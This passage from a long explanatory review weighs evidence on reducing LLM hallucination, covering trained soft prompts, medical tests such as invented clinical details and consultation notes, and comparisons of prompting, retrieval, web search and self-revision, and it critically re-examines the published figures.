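Training on the model's own right and wrong answers remedies the gap in RCSP's loss. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using a method called ASPIRE with two soft prompts of 50 vectors each. They first trained one to answer questions. The model then used it to generate ten answers to each training question, and a program labelled each answer by comparing it with the answer key. Finally, they trained the second soft prompt, placed after the answer, to make the model's next word "correct" or "wrong" to match the label. The first soft prompt stayed fixed during this stage, so learning to judge answers did not change them.

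The system scores each answer, and the developer sets the threshold below which to replace the answer with "I don't know" or pass the question to a person. The score combines the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, weighted 0.75, and the log-probability of "correct", weighted 0.25.

Chen and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for OPT-2.7B, a small and now very old model, on two grounded datasets (CoQA and SQuAD) and one closed-book dataset (TriviaQA). All the results use the first soft prompt.

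| Basis of the score | CoQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question: is the answer true or false? | 51.0% | 49.5% | 56.3% |
| Probability of the answer | 74.2% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained self-evaluation | 76.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |
| Probability and self-evaluation combined | 80.3% | 82.6% | 84.4% |

Asking this model in words whether its answer was true hardly worked, while the trained soft prompt worked fairly well. On grounded tasks, the soft prompt was a better guide to whether the answer was true than the answer's probability. On closed-book questions, where the model has no text to check the answer against, the soft prompt was worse, and adding it to the probability improved the result by less than three points. Newer models respond much better to written questions about their own answers, so the soft prompt's advantage over such questions may be smaller for them.

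The first soft prompt raised accuracy from 36.0% to 83.3% on SQuAD but only from 21.4% to 29.2% on TriviaQA. This is what one would expect if a soft prompt can teach a model to use a text but cannot supply missing facts. The untrained OPT-30B, about eleven times as large as the model with the soft prompt, got 39.4% on TriviaQA. Answer format also explains part of the contrast. Answers had to overlap closely with the wording of the answer key, so a correct but wordy answer could count as wrong. The untrained small model saw five worked examples for each TriviaQA question, which showed it how short an answer to give, but none for SQuAD.

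### Soft prompts for use with retrieved text

If soft prompts mainly help a model use a text, they might work best alongside retrieval. In *One Token Can Help!*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained 50 vectors to help a model use retrieved passages, and placed them between the passages and the question. Because the model processes its input from left to right, vectors placed there can take in information from the passages, unlike vectors at the start of the input. Before training, the vectors were copies of those representing a written instruction to answer from the passages and return only the answer.

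The table gives averages over twelve sets of questions for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the answer key. Word overlap is a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for shared words.

| | Exact match, no retrieval | Exact match, retrieval | Word overlap, no retrieval | Word overlap, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 12.6 | 19.8 | 46.2 | 51.3 |
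| Soft prompt | 16.3 | 28.4 | 52.2 | 60.2 |

The soft prompt raised the exact-match score with retrieval by 43%, but exact match depends heavily on answer style. When the model got the passages and the question with no instruction, it scored 44.0 on word overlap but 1.4 on exact match, because it seldom gave only the answer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their vectors work partly by conveying the aim and format of the task. The soft prompt added 8.9 points of word overlap with retrieval and 6.1 points without it. The 2.8-point difference roughly estimates how much the soft prompt improved the model's use of the passages.

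On PopQA, retrieved passages improved accuracy far more than training a soft prompt did, though the two worked well together. PopQA's questions cover obscure subjects and were not in the training data. With the written prompt, exact match was 16.1 without retrieval and 39.8 with it. The soft prompt raised these scores to 20.3 and 48.7. The study did not count hallucinations or abstentions, so an answer marked wrong could have been either.

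Prefix-tuning did badly in the same experiment. Its average exact match with retrieval was 4.9, lower than the written prompt's. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to where the trained values are placed. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) argues that prefix-tuning is weak in modern models because the prefix's influence is confined to the attention step. Both explanations could be true. The paper moves the trained values into a separate module outside that step and reports results on a par with LoRA, which makes small changes to the model's weights. Its tests covered instruction following, human preferences and maths, but not factual accuracy.

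The soft prompts described so far are the same for every question. *ShiftRAG* (Ko, Jeong and Kim, 2026) computes new ones for each retrieved document. Ko and colleagues argue that ordinary retrieval calculates how well each document matches the question but then passes only the text to the model. They train a small network to convert the vectors that represent the question and the document into soft tokens, which the model receives along with the text. The network scales the tokens' effect by how relevant the document is. Ko and colleagues report more accurate answers than earlier systems, but they also trained LoRA adapters for both searching and answering, so the overall gain can't be attributed to soft prompts alone.

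A soft prompt may not be the best way to make a model follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, argue that models ignore documents partly because the soft prompt's vectors, the document and the question all compete for the same attention. They keep the original weights fixed but add to every layer a small trained module that processes the document through a separate attention step. To test it, they gave models passages with deliberately false statements and measured how often the answers followed the passage. Qwen3-4B's answers did so for 20.0% of science questions with ordinary retrieval and for 69.0% with the module.

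However, the module lowered accuracy on medical exam questions with accurate passages. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 86.3% with ordinary retrieval to 73.7% with the module. The larger Qwen3-14B lost less than one percentage point, while Llama 3.1 8B lost about 31. Yu and colleagues trained their module on passages with false statements but gave ordinary retrieval no training. They also did not test a soft prompt trained on the same passages, which would have shown whether the separate attention step was necessary.

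## Evidence from medicine: tests, hospital use and systematic reviews

Making a model follow its source helps only if the source is right. A patient's message or a doctor's note can contain a mistake, and a model that builds on it gives advice that fits the text but is wrong. Most tests of hallucination on professional tasks come from medicine, and they measure how often models accept false information from a prompt and how often they add false information themselves.

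### Cases with an invented detail

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease, and had physicians check them. The inventions included a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). Six models answered under three conditions, producing 5,400 answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining what the test result meant.

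With default settings, the models did this in 66% of cases on average. A cautionary prompt lowered the average to 44%, and GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. The prompt was a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the researchers work. In the release, one of the researchers says the prompt cut errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third.

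Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. Removing randomness doesn't help when a model's most likely answer treats the invented test as real, because the model then gives that answer every time.

GPT-5 accepted more invented details than GPT-4o by default, but fewer after a warning. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted them in 65% of cases without a cautionary prompt and 7.67% with one (which would be 23 of 300), a reduction of about 88%. Both models are now old, but the results show that a newer model is not necessarily safer by default, though it may respond better to instructions.

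These experiments test whether a model accepts a false premise, not whether it can recall medical facts. The model can avoid the error just by treating the term as unsupported. The same was true of the satirical questions and invented software packages in earlier experiments, where wording also had large effects. A warning that works here may not help when the model has to answer a question about a real drug's dose from memory.

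The warning might also make models flag true details as doubtful. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The PopQA experiment gives some reason for concern, since GPT-5 mini gave only about half as many right answers with the plain "I don't know" instruction.

Most details in real cases are true, so even a small amount of needless doubt could matter. Suppose that one case in 100 contains a false detail. In 10,000 cases, the warning would stop GPT-4o from accepting about 30 of the 100 false details. If it also made the model question a true detail in 1% of the other 9,900 cases, it would cause 99 needless doubts, or about three for every error prevented. That may be acceptable if a doubt only leads someone to check the patient's chart, and unacceptable if it leads the model to ignore a real symptom. A fair test would give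 the model a second version of each case, with a rare but real test or disease in place of the invented one, and count how often the warning made the model question it.

Omar and colleagues later published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, with 20 models and 3.4 million prompts based on discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. But according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, all of these prompts also contained fabricated medical information, so the larger sample does not by itself show how models treat true details.

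*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on another study led by Mount Sinai, in which short reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The rate fell for 19 of the 20 models. This is good evidence that reminders influence many models, but a harmful choice is not the same as a hallucination, because a model can follow a dangerous instruction without stating anything false.

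### Notes from consultations

Writing a clinical note from a consultation is a grounded task, and omissions can do harm as well as inventions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of error in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, each on 25 transcripts, and changed the prompt or the procedure between experiments. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. This method is much more reliable than grading by a model judge.

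Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, or about four for every ten notes. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Omissions were more common but less often major. The notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major.

The table gives the published counts for five of the experiments, each covering 25 notes.

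| | Major hallucinations | All hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: structured prompt | 4 | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| Experiment 8: revised structured prompt | 1 | not reported | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 5: facts extracted first | 25 | 54 | 47 | 188 |
| Experiment 6: output as data fields | not reported | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Experiment 11: data fields, revised prompt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 54 |

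Asgari and colleagues emphasise that major hallucinations fell by 75% between Experiments 3 and 8, from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would still split at least this unevenly by chance about three times in eight. Experiment 8 also had slightly more hallucinations than Experiment 1, which used the original prompt, though most were minor.

The evidence that better prompts reduced omissions is stronger. Between Experiments 6 and 11, major omissions fell from 61 to zero, minor omissions fell by more than half, and hallucinations did not increase. This is an improvement in coverage, unlike the gains that come from making a model write less.

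The prompts improved mainly by becoming more specific. The prompt in Experiment 3 called the model "highly accurate" and told it that "every decision you take is life or death". Experiment 8 dropped both phrases and added a detailed template, the option of marking a problem's status as "unknown", and instructions to preserve quantities and record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. Both prompts forbade adding anything that was not in the transcript. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which of them helped, but the urgent language was evidently unnecessary. Stressing accuracy made no difference in the test on research paper authorship.

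In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of concise facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. Hallucinations rose from 9 in Experiment 3 to 54, more than a quarter of all those found in the 18 experiments. Perhaps the short facts left out context, such as whether a symptom was current or the patient had denied having it, and the model filled the gaps when it wrote the note. Splitting a task into steps helped Chain-of-Verification, but each extra step can also introduce errors that the next step repeats.

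The best results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same transcripts and used each result to plan the next change. They were also testing prompts from their own product, and one of them, Dominic Pimenta, works for the London company Tortus AI.

Their comparison with human note-takers is also too favourable to the model. An earlier study found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Asgari and colleagues compare this with only the major errors in their best experiments, such as 10 major omissions in 25 notes. With minor omissions included, the model left out 3.4 relevant sentences per note in Experiment 8 and 2.2 in Experiment 11. The model still does better, but by much less, and the two studies used different reviewers.

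### Shorter explanations in triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 78 triage cases with urgency labels that physicians had agreed on. The models had to choose one of four levels of urgency and explain their choice. The ordinary prompt allowed up to 150 words of explanation, while a stricter one limited the reasoning to two or three sentences.

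The stricter prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.0% to 74.4% and lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's from 50.0% to 29.5%. Accuracy also fell by 3.9 points for Gemma 2 9B and 2.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy here means choosing the right level of urgency, so these figures don't measure how often the models hallucinated. Marimuthu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 depends on long reasoning, while Mistral's longer answers mostly add noise.

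The explanation for DeepSeek-R1 is plausible but may be incomplete. For 34 of the cases, either of two levels counted as correct, so choosing at random would give an accuracy of about 36%. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than that with the stricter prompt. It may have systematically chosen levels that were too low, or failed to answer in the required form. Chance also affects the results more than it would with 78 independent cases, because the cases are 39 patients described in two versions each.

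A separate measure of hallucination is the share of explanations that add no clinical details to those in the patient's message. For Gemma, this share rose from 43.6% to 74.4% with the stricter prompt. Marimuthu and colleagues conclude that limiting the reasoning reduces fabrication, but a shorter explanation also has less room for additions of any kind. The model used as judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was instructed to be strict and could reject sensible inferences, such as how the symptoms might develop.

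Marimuthu and colleagues support the judge's reliability mainly with two answers that it flagged as hallucinations, and one of these is doubtful. A man caring for a six-week-old baby reported constant crying and suicidal thoughts, and Mistral suggested postpartum depression. The researchers call this diagnosis biologically impossible, but doctors do recognise postpartum depression in fathers.

The judge's rule may also explain why more data appeared to make the explanations worse. When the prompt included vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose by 15.4 points, but the share of its explanations that added no details fell from 51.3% to 10.3%. If the judge compared explanations only with the patient's message, it would have counted correct references to the laboratory results as invented details.

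*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a broader study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, found that both step-by-step reasoning and searching for information reduced medical hallucinations, although a substantial number remained. Marimuthu and colleagues, summarising a later version of the study, report that 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations came from faulty reasoning rather than missing facts.

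Prompting can change how a model reasons but cannot supply facts, so this result suggests that prompting could help. However, if these errors remained after the models had reasoned step by step, more prompting of the same kind may not remove them. The percentages are also uncertain. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, point out that the close reading covered only 20 published case reports and that the annotators' agreement was moderate. Kim and colleagues also define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content, which covers more than false or unsupported statements.

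### Nursing handovers in Taiwan

A prompt that works fairly well in a test may still not be safe enough for a hospital. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three hospitals in Taiwan introduced in October 2024. When a nurse prepares to hand a patient over to the next shift, a program fetches the patient's records and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the handover document, section by section. The nurse must then review, correct and confirm it.

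Each section has its own prompt, with instructions to use only the data provided and to avoid new values, assumptions and inferences. During development, the model still sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The hospitals tightened the prompts and required nurses to check every draft, but judged the remaining risk for vital signs "clinically unacceptable". The system now displays vital signs directly from the record.

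This was a sensible decision, because an ordinary program can copy a temperature from a database without error. Chen and colleagues thought the model was more reliable at selecting and condensing findings from radiology and examination reports, but they did not measure its accuracy on either task.

The ban on inferences is also hard to apply to the whole document. In one prompt, the model has to write "comprehensive nursing care recommendations", including priorities and what to monitor. It can't do this without going beyond the recorded facts, so that part of the document relies especially on the nurse's judgement.

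From October to December 2024, nurses edited about 73% of roughly 327,000 drafts. The share ranged from 51% to 86%, depending on the hospital, shift and month. At one hospital, the counts of edited drafts for October and November are identical on all three shifts, so some of those counts are probably wrong. The share of edited drafts is not an error rate, because Chen and colleagues did not record why nurses made changes, and many edits may have added information or changed the style.

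A draft that nurses left unedited may still contain errors. They spent an average of one to just over two minutes reviewing and revising each document, and may have missed some. Comparing a sample of the confirmed documents with the patients' records would show how well the checking works.

### Two reviews of the medical literature

Two reviews from 2026 give no estimate of how much prompting alone reduces hallucination in medicine. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) includes 44 studies, of which 18 concern retrieval, 12 concern databases of linked medical facts, and 10 concern self-reflection, with some studies counted in several categories. The review has no separate category for prompting, though it includes step-by-step reasoning under self-reflection. Basu and Huynh conclude that retrieval from good medical sources seems to be a minimum requirement for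 responsible use, and that combinations of methods work best.

The review lists reductions in hallucination of 30–50% for retrieval, 20–35% for self-reflection and 85–95% for systems in which experts check the output. These ranges aren't comparable, because in the text of the review the 85–95% is the accuracy of the systems with expert checking, and the 20–35% is an improvement in factual accuracy. A system that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, for example, has halved its errors, not removed 90% of them.

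The underlying studies are also weak. Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality, and most did not report standardised measurements. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, which would have combined their results into an overall effect. Seven of the 44 are themselves reviews, so the review may count some experiments more than once. Basu and Huynh also warn that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Their search ended in April 2025, before the journal articles on invented details and consultation notes came out.

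The evidence for self-reflection includes the three-loop procedure of Ji and colleagues, which improved accuracy much less in human ratings than on automatic measures. Basu and Huynh cite a 2024 paper by Gadiko to support the claim that Chain-of-Verification works in medicine. Heydari and Alavi classify the same paper as theory or opinion and note that it gives little detail about its methods.

One study in the review was a large exercise in which people tried to make ChatGPT give bad medical answers. Indirect questions in an assertive tone were particularly effective at causing hallucinations. This fits Phare's finding that many models refute fewer false claims when the user sounds confident.

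Heydari and Alavi searched for work published up to July 2026, found 2,051 records and kept 21 sources. Only five report experiments, and the other 16 are reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. Structured prompts are among the measures the sources mention most often, but these mentions are recommendations rather than successful tests. Heydari and Alavi did not use the opinion pieces to judge effectiveness. They describe prompting and automatic checking as complementary safeguards that cannot replace expert review.

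This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on very little direct evidence about prompting. Of the five experimental studies, two test retrieval systems, one compares eight AI systems on pharmacy cases, and one tests feedback for students rather than medical answers. Only the study by Kim and colleagues measures how a prompting technique, step-by-step reasoning, affects medical hallucinations. The 21 sources do not include the experiments with invented details or the study of consultation notes, although both appeared in 2025, well before the search ended. Both reviews conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps, but they are not independent on this point because Basu and Huynh also rely on Kim and colleagues.

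## Comparisons with retrieval

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from, so accuracy depends more on the search results and less on what the model learned in training. The search may miss the right document or return one that is wrong or out of date, and the model may draw the wrong answer from a good one.

Let r be the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer, u the model's accuracy on those questions, and v its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

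ru + (1−r)v.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large r can be. Its best search method put 93% of the relevant documents among the first seven results. The next step, picking out the relevant passages, scored 83% for paragraphs and 72.5% for single sentences. If the document and paragraph scores can be multiplied, about 77% of the relevant paragraphs reached the model. Real patients' questions would probably be harder to match, because GPT-3.5 wrote the test questions from the same web pages that the program searched.

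If r is 0.77, u is 0.95 and v is 0.30, accuracy with retrieval is about 80%. That is a gain of 30 points for a model that gets 50% right from memory, but a loss of 10 for one that gets 90% right. A strong model could raise v by ignoring useless documents and relying on its memory, but many systems prevent this by telling the model to use only the documents.

### Prompting and retrieval on the same questions

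Few researchers have tested prompting or self-refinement against retrieval with the same model and questions, and the existing comparisons have serious weaknesses. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared step-by-step prompting, retrieval, self-consistency and a method they call self-verification. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 on 500 questions from each of three datasets. Every method beat a plain prompt, and retrieval combined with step-by-step prompting did better than either alone. Self-verification did best overall, with about 90% accuracy on claims checked against Wikipedia and about 80% on TruthfulQA.

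However, the self-verification prompt contained the correct answer as well as retrieved documents. The model only had to judge whether its draft matched, so the result doesn't show how well self-refinement would work for a user. Retrieval was also made easier. For one set, the program passed on the dataset's own background text supporting each correct answer. For the Wikipedia claims, it searched only the articles that the dataset lists as evidence, which a real search engine would first have to find.

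*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison on a narrower task. Seven open models read 1,268 descriptions of epileptic seizures and estimated which of seven brain regions each seizure started in. The study compared plain self-consistency with a version that also showed the model three similar cases with known answers and shuffled the order of the regions in the prompt. The combined version scored higher for six of the seven models, but a test that counts only the cases on which the two methods differ confirmed the gain only for Mistral 7B.

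Retrieved cases can also reveal the answer when the database contains near-duplicates. A program that copied the answer of the most similar case, without using a language model, scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 49.0 when Yuan and colleagues prevented cases from the same publication from serving as examples for one another.

The clearest comparison of a written prompt with retrieval comes from dentistry. Some dental patients need antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, asked models 28 true/false questions about the 2021 American guideline, five times each. They tested a role prompt ("You are an experienced dentist") and retrieval from the guideline, and took the no-retrieval figures from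 their earlier study. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

| | No retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| No role prompt | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Role prompt | 80.0% | 84.3% |

The combination did best, but it gave only eight more correct answers out of 140 than the plain prompt. Retrieval without the role prompt lowered accuracy for the other two models compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of these retrieval effects was statistically significant.

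Rewthamrongsris and colleagues also tested seven newer models with retrieval only. Across all ten models, the role prompt raised accuracy by about six points on average, or fewer than two questions. They write that every model improved, but in their table o3-mini fell from 81.4% to 79.3%.

The researchers offer two explanations for why retrieval failed. Large models had probably learned the guideline already, so they had little to gain from retrieving it. The guideline also puts much of the key information in tables, and the program had cut the text into pieces of about 1,000 characters, which may have made the tables hard to find or read.

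A third possible reason is that the grading counted uncertain answers and refusals as wrong. With retrieval and no role prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1%, below the 50% expected by chance. It gave the same response in all five runs for 27 of the 28 questions, which doesn't look like random guessing. The model may have declined to answer when the passages didn't settle the question. If so, its low accuracy would be a poor measure of how often it hallucinated.

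In a letter to the journal, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) add that overall accuracy does not distinguish dangerous errors from less dangerous ones. Withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve is much worse than giving them to a patient at low risk. They also argue that a result depends on the whole system, including the prompt, the search settings and the model, so it may not hold when any of these changes.

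The best comparison for soft prompts is the earlier PopQA experiment with Mistral 7B, where retrieval improved accuracy far more than a trained soft prompt did. Retrieval could probably add more in that experiment than in the endocarditis study because PopQA's subjects are obscure, while the endocarditis guideline is well known.

### Medical trials with and without retrieval

Other studies compare a model with and without documents but do not test prompting or self-refinement as an alternative. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in consultations before hip replacements at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A doctor typed in the patients' questions and read out the answers. Twelve patients received answers from ordinary ChatGPT and twelve from a version that could read the hospital's document about the operation.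 Doctors found hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers (38%) without the document and in 5 of 52 (10%) with it.

For four of the five hallucinations in the retrieval group, the document had no information on the question. The prompt limited the model to the document but had no instruction for when the answer was missing. An instruction to say that the answer was missing might have prevented some of these errors.

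The fall from 38% to 10% probably overstates the benefit of the document. Donner and colleagues assigned patients to groups in order of arrival, not at random, and the two groups asked different questions. Answers with retrieval were also shorter, averaging 91 words instead of 283, which left less room for errors. Per thousand words, the difference was much smaller, with about 1.4 hallucinated answers without the document and 1.1 with it. Patients may still be better off with short answers that are usually right, but asking the model to be brief might have achieved part of the gain without any document.

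*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough to run inside a hospital, with and without retrieval on the same 100 invented cases. The cases concerned contrast media, the substances that make blood vessels and organs visible in a scan. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the answers without retrieval and in none of the answers with it. In one case, the model without retrieval recommended a total dose of 5–10 mL for a child weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it recommended 22.5–30 mL, based on the child's weight.

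Zero errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and only one radiologist judged the main results. Wada and colleagues use "zero hallucinations" to mean no clinically dangerous misinformation, not perfect answers. Three cloud models, including GPT-4o mini, also had no hallucinations, even without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above the small model with retrieval. A hospital that could send its data to an outside company might therefore have avoided these errors by using a stronger model without retrieval.

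Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) report in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on Swedish medical exam questions from 52.15% to 65.57%. They warn that they could choose documents to suit the test because they knew what kinds of question it contained. The experiment shows that well-matched documents help, but not that a hospital would have such documents for its own questions.

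The two percentages also seem to come from different sets of questions. The first matches 279 correct answers out of 535, the whole test, and the second matches 320 out of 488, the part used for retrieval. Depending on which questions were left out, the gain on the 488 shared questions could be anywhere from 8 to 18 points.

Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because Moëll and colleagues marked an answer wrong if, for example, it lacked the option's letter. Gemini's low starting score suggests that this happened often, since it was below the 61% scored by Gemma 2 9B, a small, older Google model.

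The systems that used retrieval scored lowest in a Japanese study of lifestyle advice for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Makino, She and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, had five specialists rate answers without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o without retrieval agreed with the scientific consensus in 88% of ratings, and a human specialist in 80%. A system that retrieved text from prepared questions and answers reached 67%, and one that searched medical abstracts reached 62%.

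This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because both retrieval systems used the older GPT-4 and a program translated their answers from English into Japanese, while GPT-4o answered directly in Japanese. The raters found incorrect content in 29% of the answers from each retrieval system, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. These ratings conflict with Makino and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval suppressed hallucination.

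### Web search on and off

Search removes most errors on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites SimpleQA scores of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. Without search, GPT-4o correctly answered about a third of the questions in the cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so scores have little room to improve.

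Fan and colleagues built a harder test, with questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions, and every answer must cite sources for its factual claims. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source is wrong or doesn't support it. For programming, the hallucination rate is the share of whole answers that use a nonexistent package or function. The table shows hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025.

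| | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

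Without search, the models had to cite sources from memory, and a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. The high rates without search therefore do not mean that most of the claims were false. Search helps models cite the right source, so the test probably exaggerates how much search improves the truth of the claims themselves.

Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions by 13 points, and search added nothing. On medical guidelines, search lowered the rate by 25 points, while reasoning made no real difference. Many of the legal questions, including some from bar exams, require the model to apply established rules, which it may already know. The medical questions come from particular guidelines, whose details are harder to recall.

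Search was much better at preventing wrong references than unsupported claims. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, these shares fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the search results, so they often couldn't read the papers they cited. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedias, which probably explains part of the difference between the two models.

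### Wrong sources and better searches

Accuracy depends on the quality of the sources as well as on whether the model searches. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025), three versions of Perplexity's search assistant answered 130 neurology questions twice, first searching the open web and then searching only two sites linked to the American Academy of Neurology. The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the weakest version, and from 80% to 88% and 81% to 89% for the other two.

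The restriction had an advantage in this test because Masanneck and colleagues based their questions on the Academy's own guidelines. A user with a broader range of questions would have to know in advance which sites to trust, and could miss answers published elsewhere. When the weakest version cited a news site, blog or general health portal, its odds of a better rating halved. The effect was not significant for the strongest version, so better models may be less affected by some poor sources.

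Even a good source can lower a model's accuracy if it doesn't suit the question. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite an experiment in which passages from a standard medical textbook changed models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%. Another study they cite found that some models are easily misled by irrelevant documents and do better when the useful text comes before or after the question than when it is in the middle of the prompt.

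A possible remedy is to search more than once. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a system that splits a question into possible diagnoses, looks up each one in a radiology reference work and combines the evidence. This consistently improved accuracy in tests with 25 models. But the system adds reasoning as well as documents, so the gain does not come from better searching alone.

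### Revising a draft against evidence

Self-refinement and retrieval can also work together. In *CRITIC* (2023), the model drafts an answer, checks it with an outside tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and rewrites it using what the tool returns. The model repeats this until the answer passes the check or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The method uses worked examples in the prompt and requires no training.

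Retrieved evidence removes the main limit on self-refinement, because a search can supply a fact that the model never learned. In the formula for revision, this raises the share of wrong drafts that the model repairs. The share of correct drafts that it spoils could rise or fall depending on the quality of the source, since a bad source could lead the model to change a correct answer.

Revision without evidence gives smaller and less reliable gains than revision with it. In one of the better results without evidence, Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 3.7 points. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this kind of revision with GPT-3.5, which wrote several candidate answers, reflected on them and then produced a final answer. A control kept the candidates but left out the reflection, to isolate its effect. Reflection significantly improved results on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions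 but lowered accuracy by about 4% on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, where reflecting does not supply a missing fact.

These figures are not directly comparable with the gain of about 24 points from retrieval on PopQA, because the models and questions differ. But they are consistent with the expectation that retrieval helps more than self-refinement when the model lacks the fact.

Whether to search before or after writing the draft is a harder question, and the checklist of Kamoi and colleagues would require comparing the two. A draft could suggest more precise search terms, but it can also mislead. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again in later ones. Checking each claim without showing the model its draft, as the factored version of Chain-of-Verification does, might reduce this problem.

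A critic with access to evidence can also still be wrong. To grade answers, Fan and colleagues built a program that searches for each claim's source and reads the full text, much as an evidence-guided critic would. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for an older program that reads only the short extracts in search results. The sample had only about 120 claims, so the difference is about seven claims.

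Revision after retrieval can also delete useful content, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' heart-failure system, which used GPT-3.5 to refine its answers in a second step. The answers' overlap with the reference answers rose by 24%, which suggests that this step removed irrelevant text. But a measure of how much of the reference answers' wording they contained fell by 13%. The refined answers were more concise but less complete, much like the biographies that Chain-of-Verification revised from memory.

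### Common, rare and recent facts, and documents in hand

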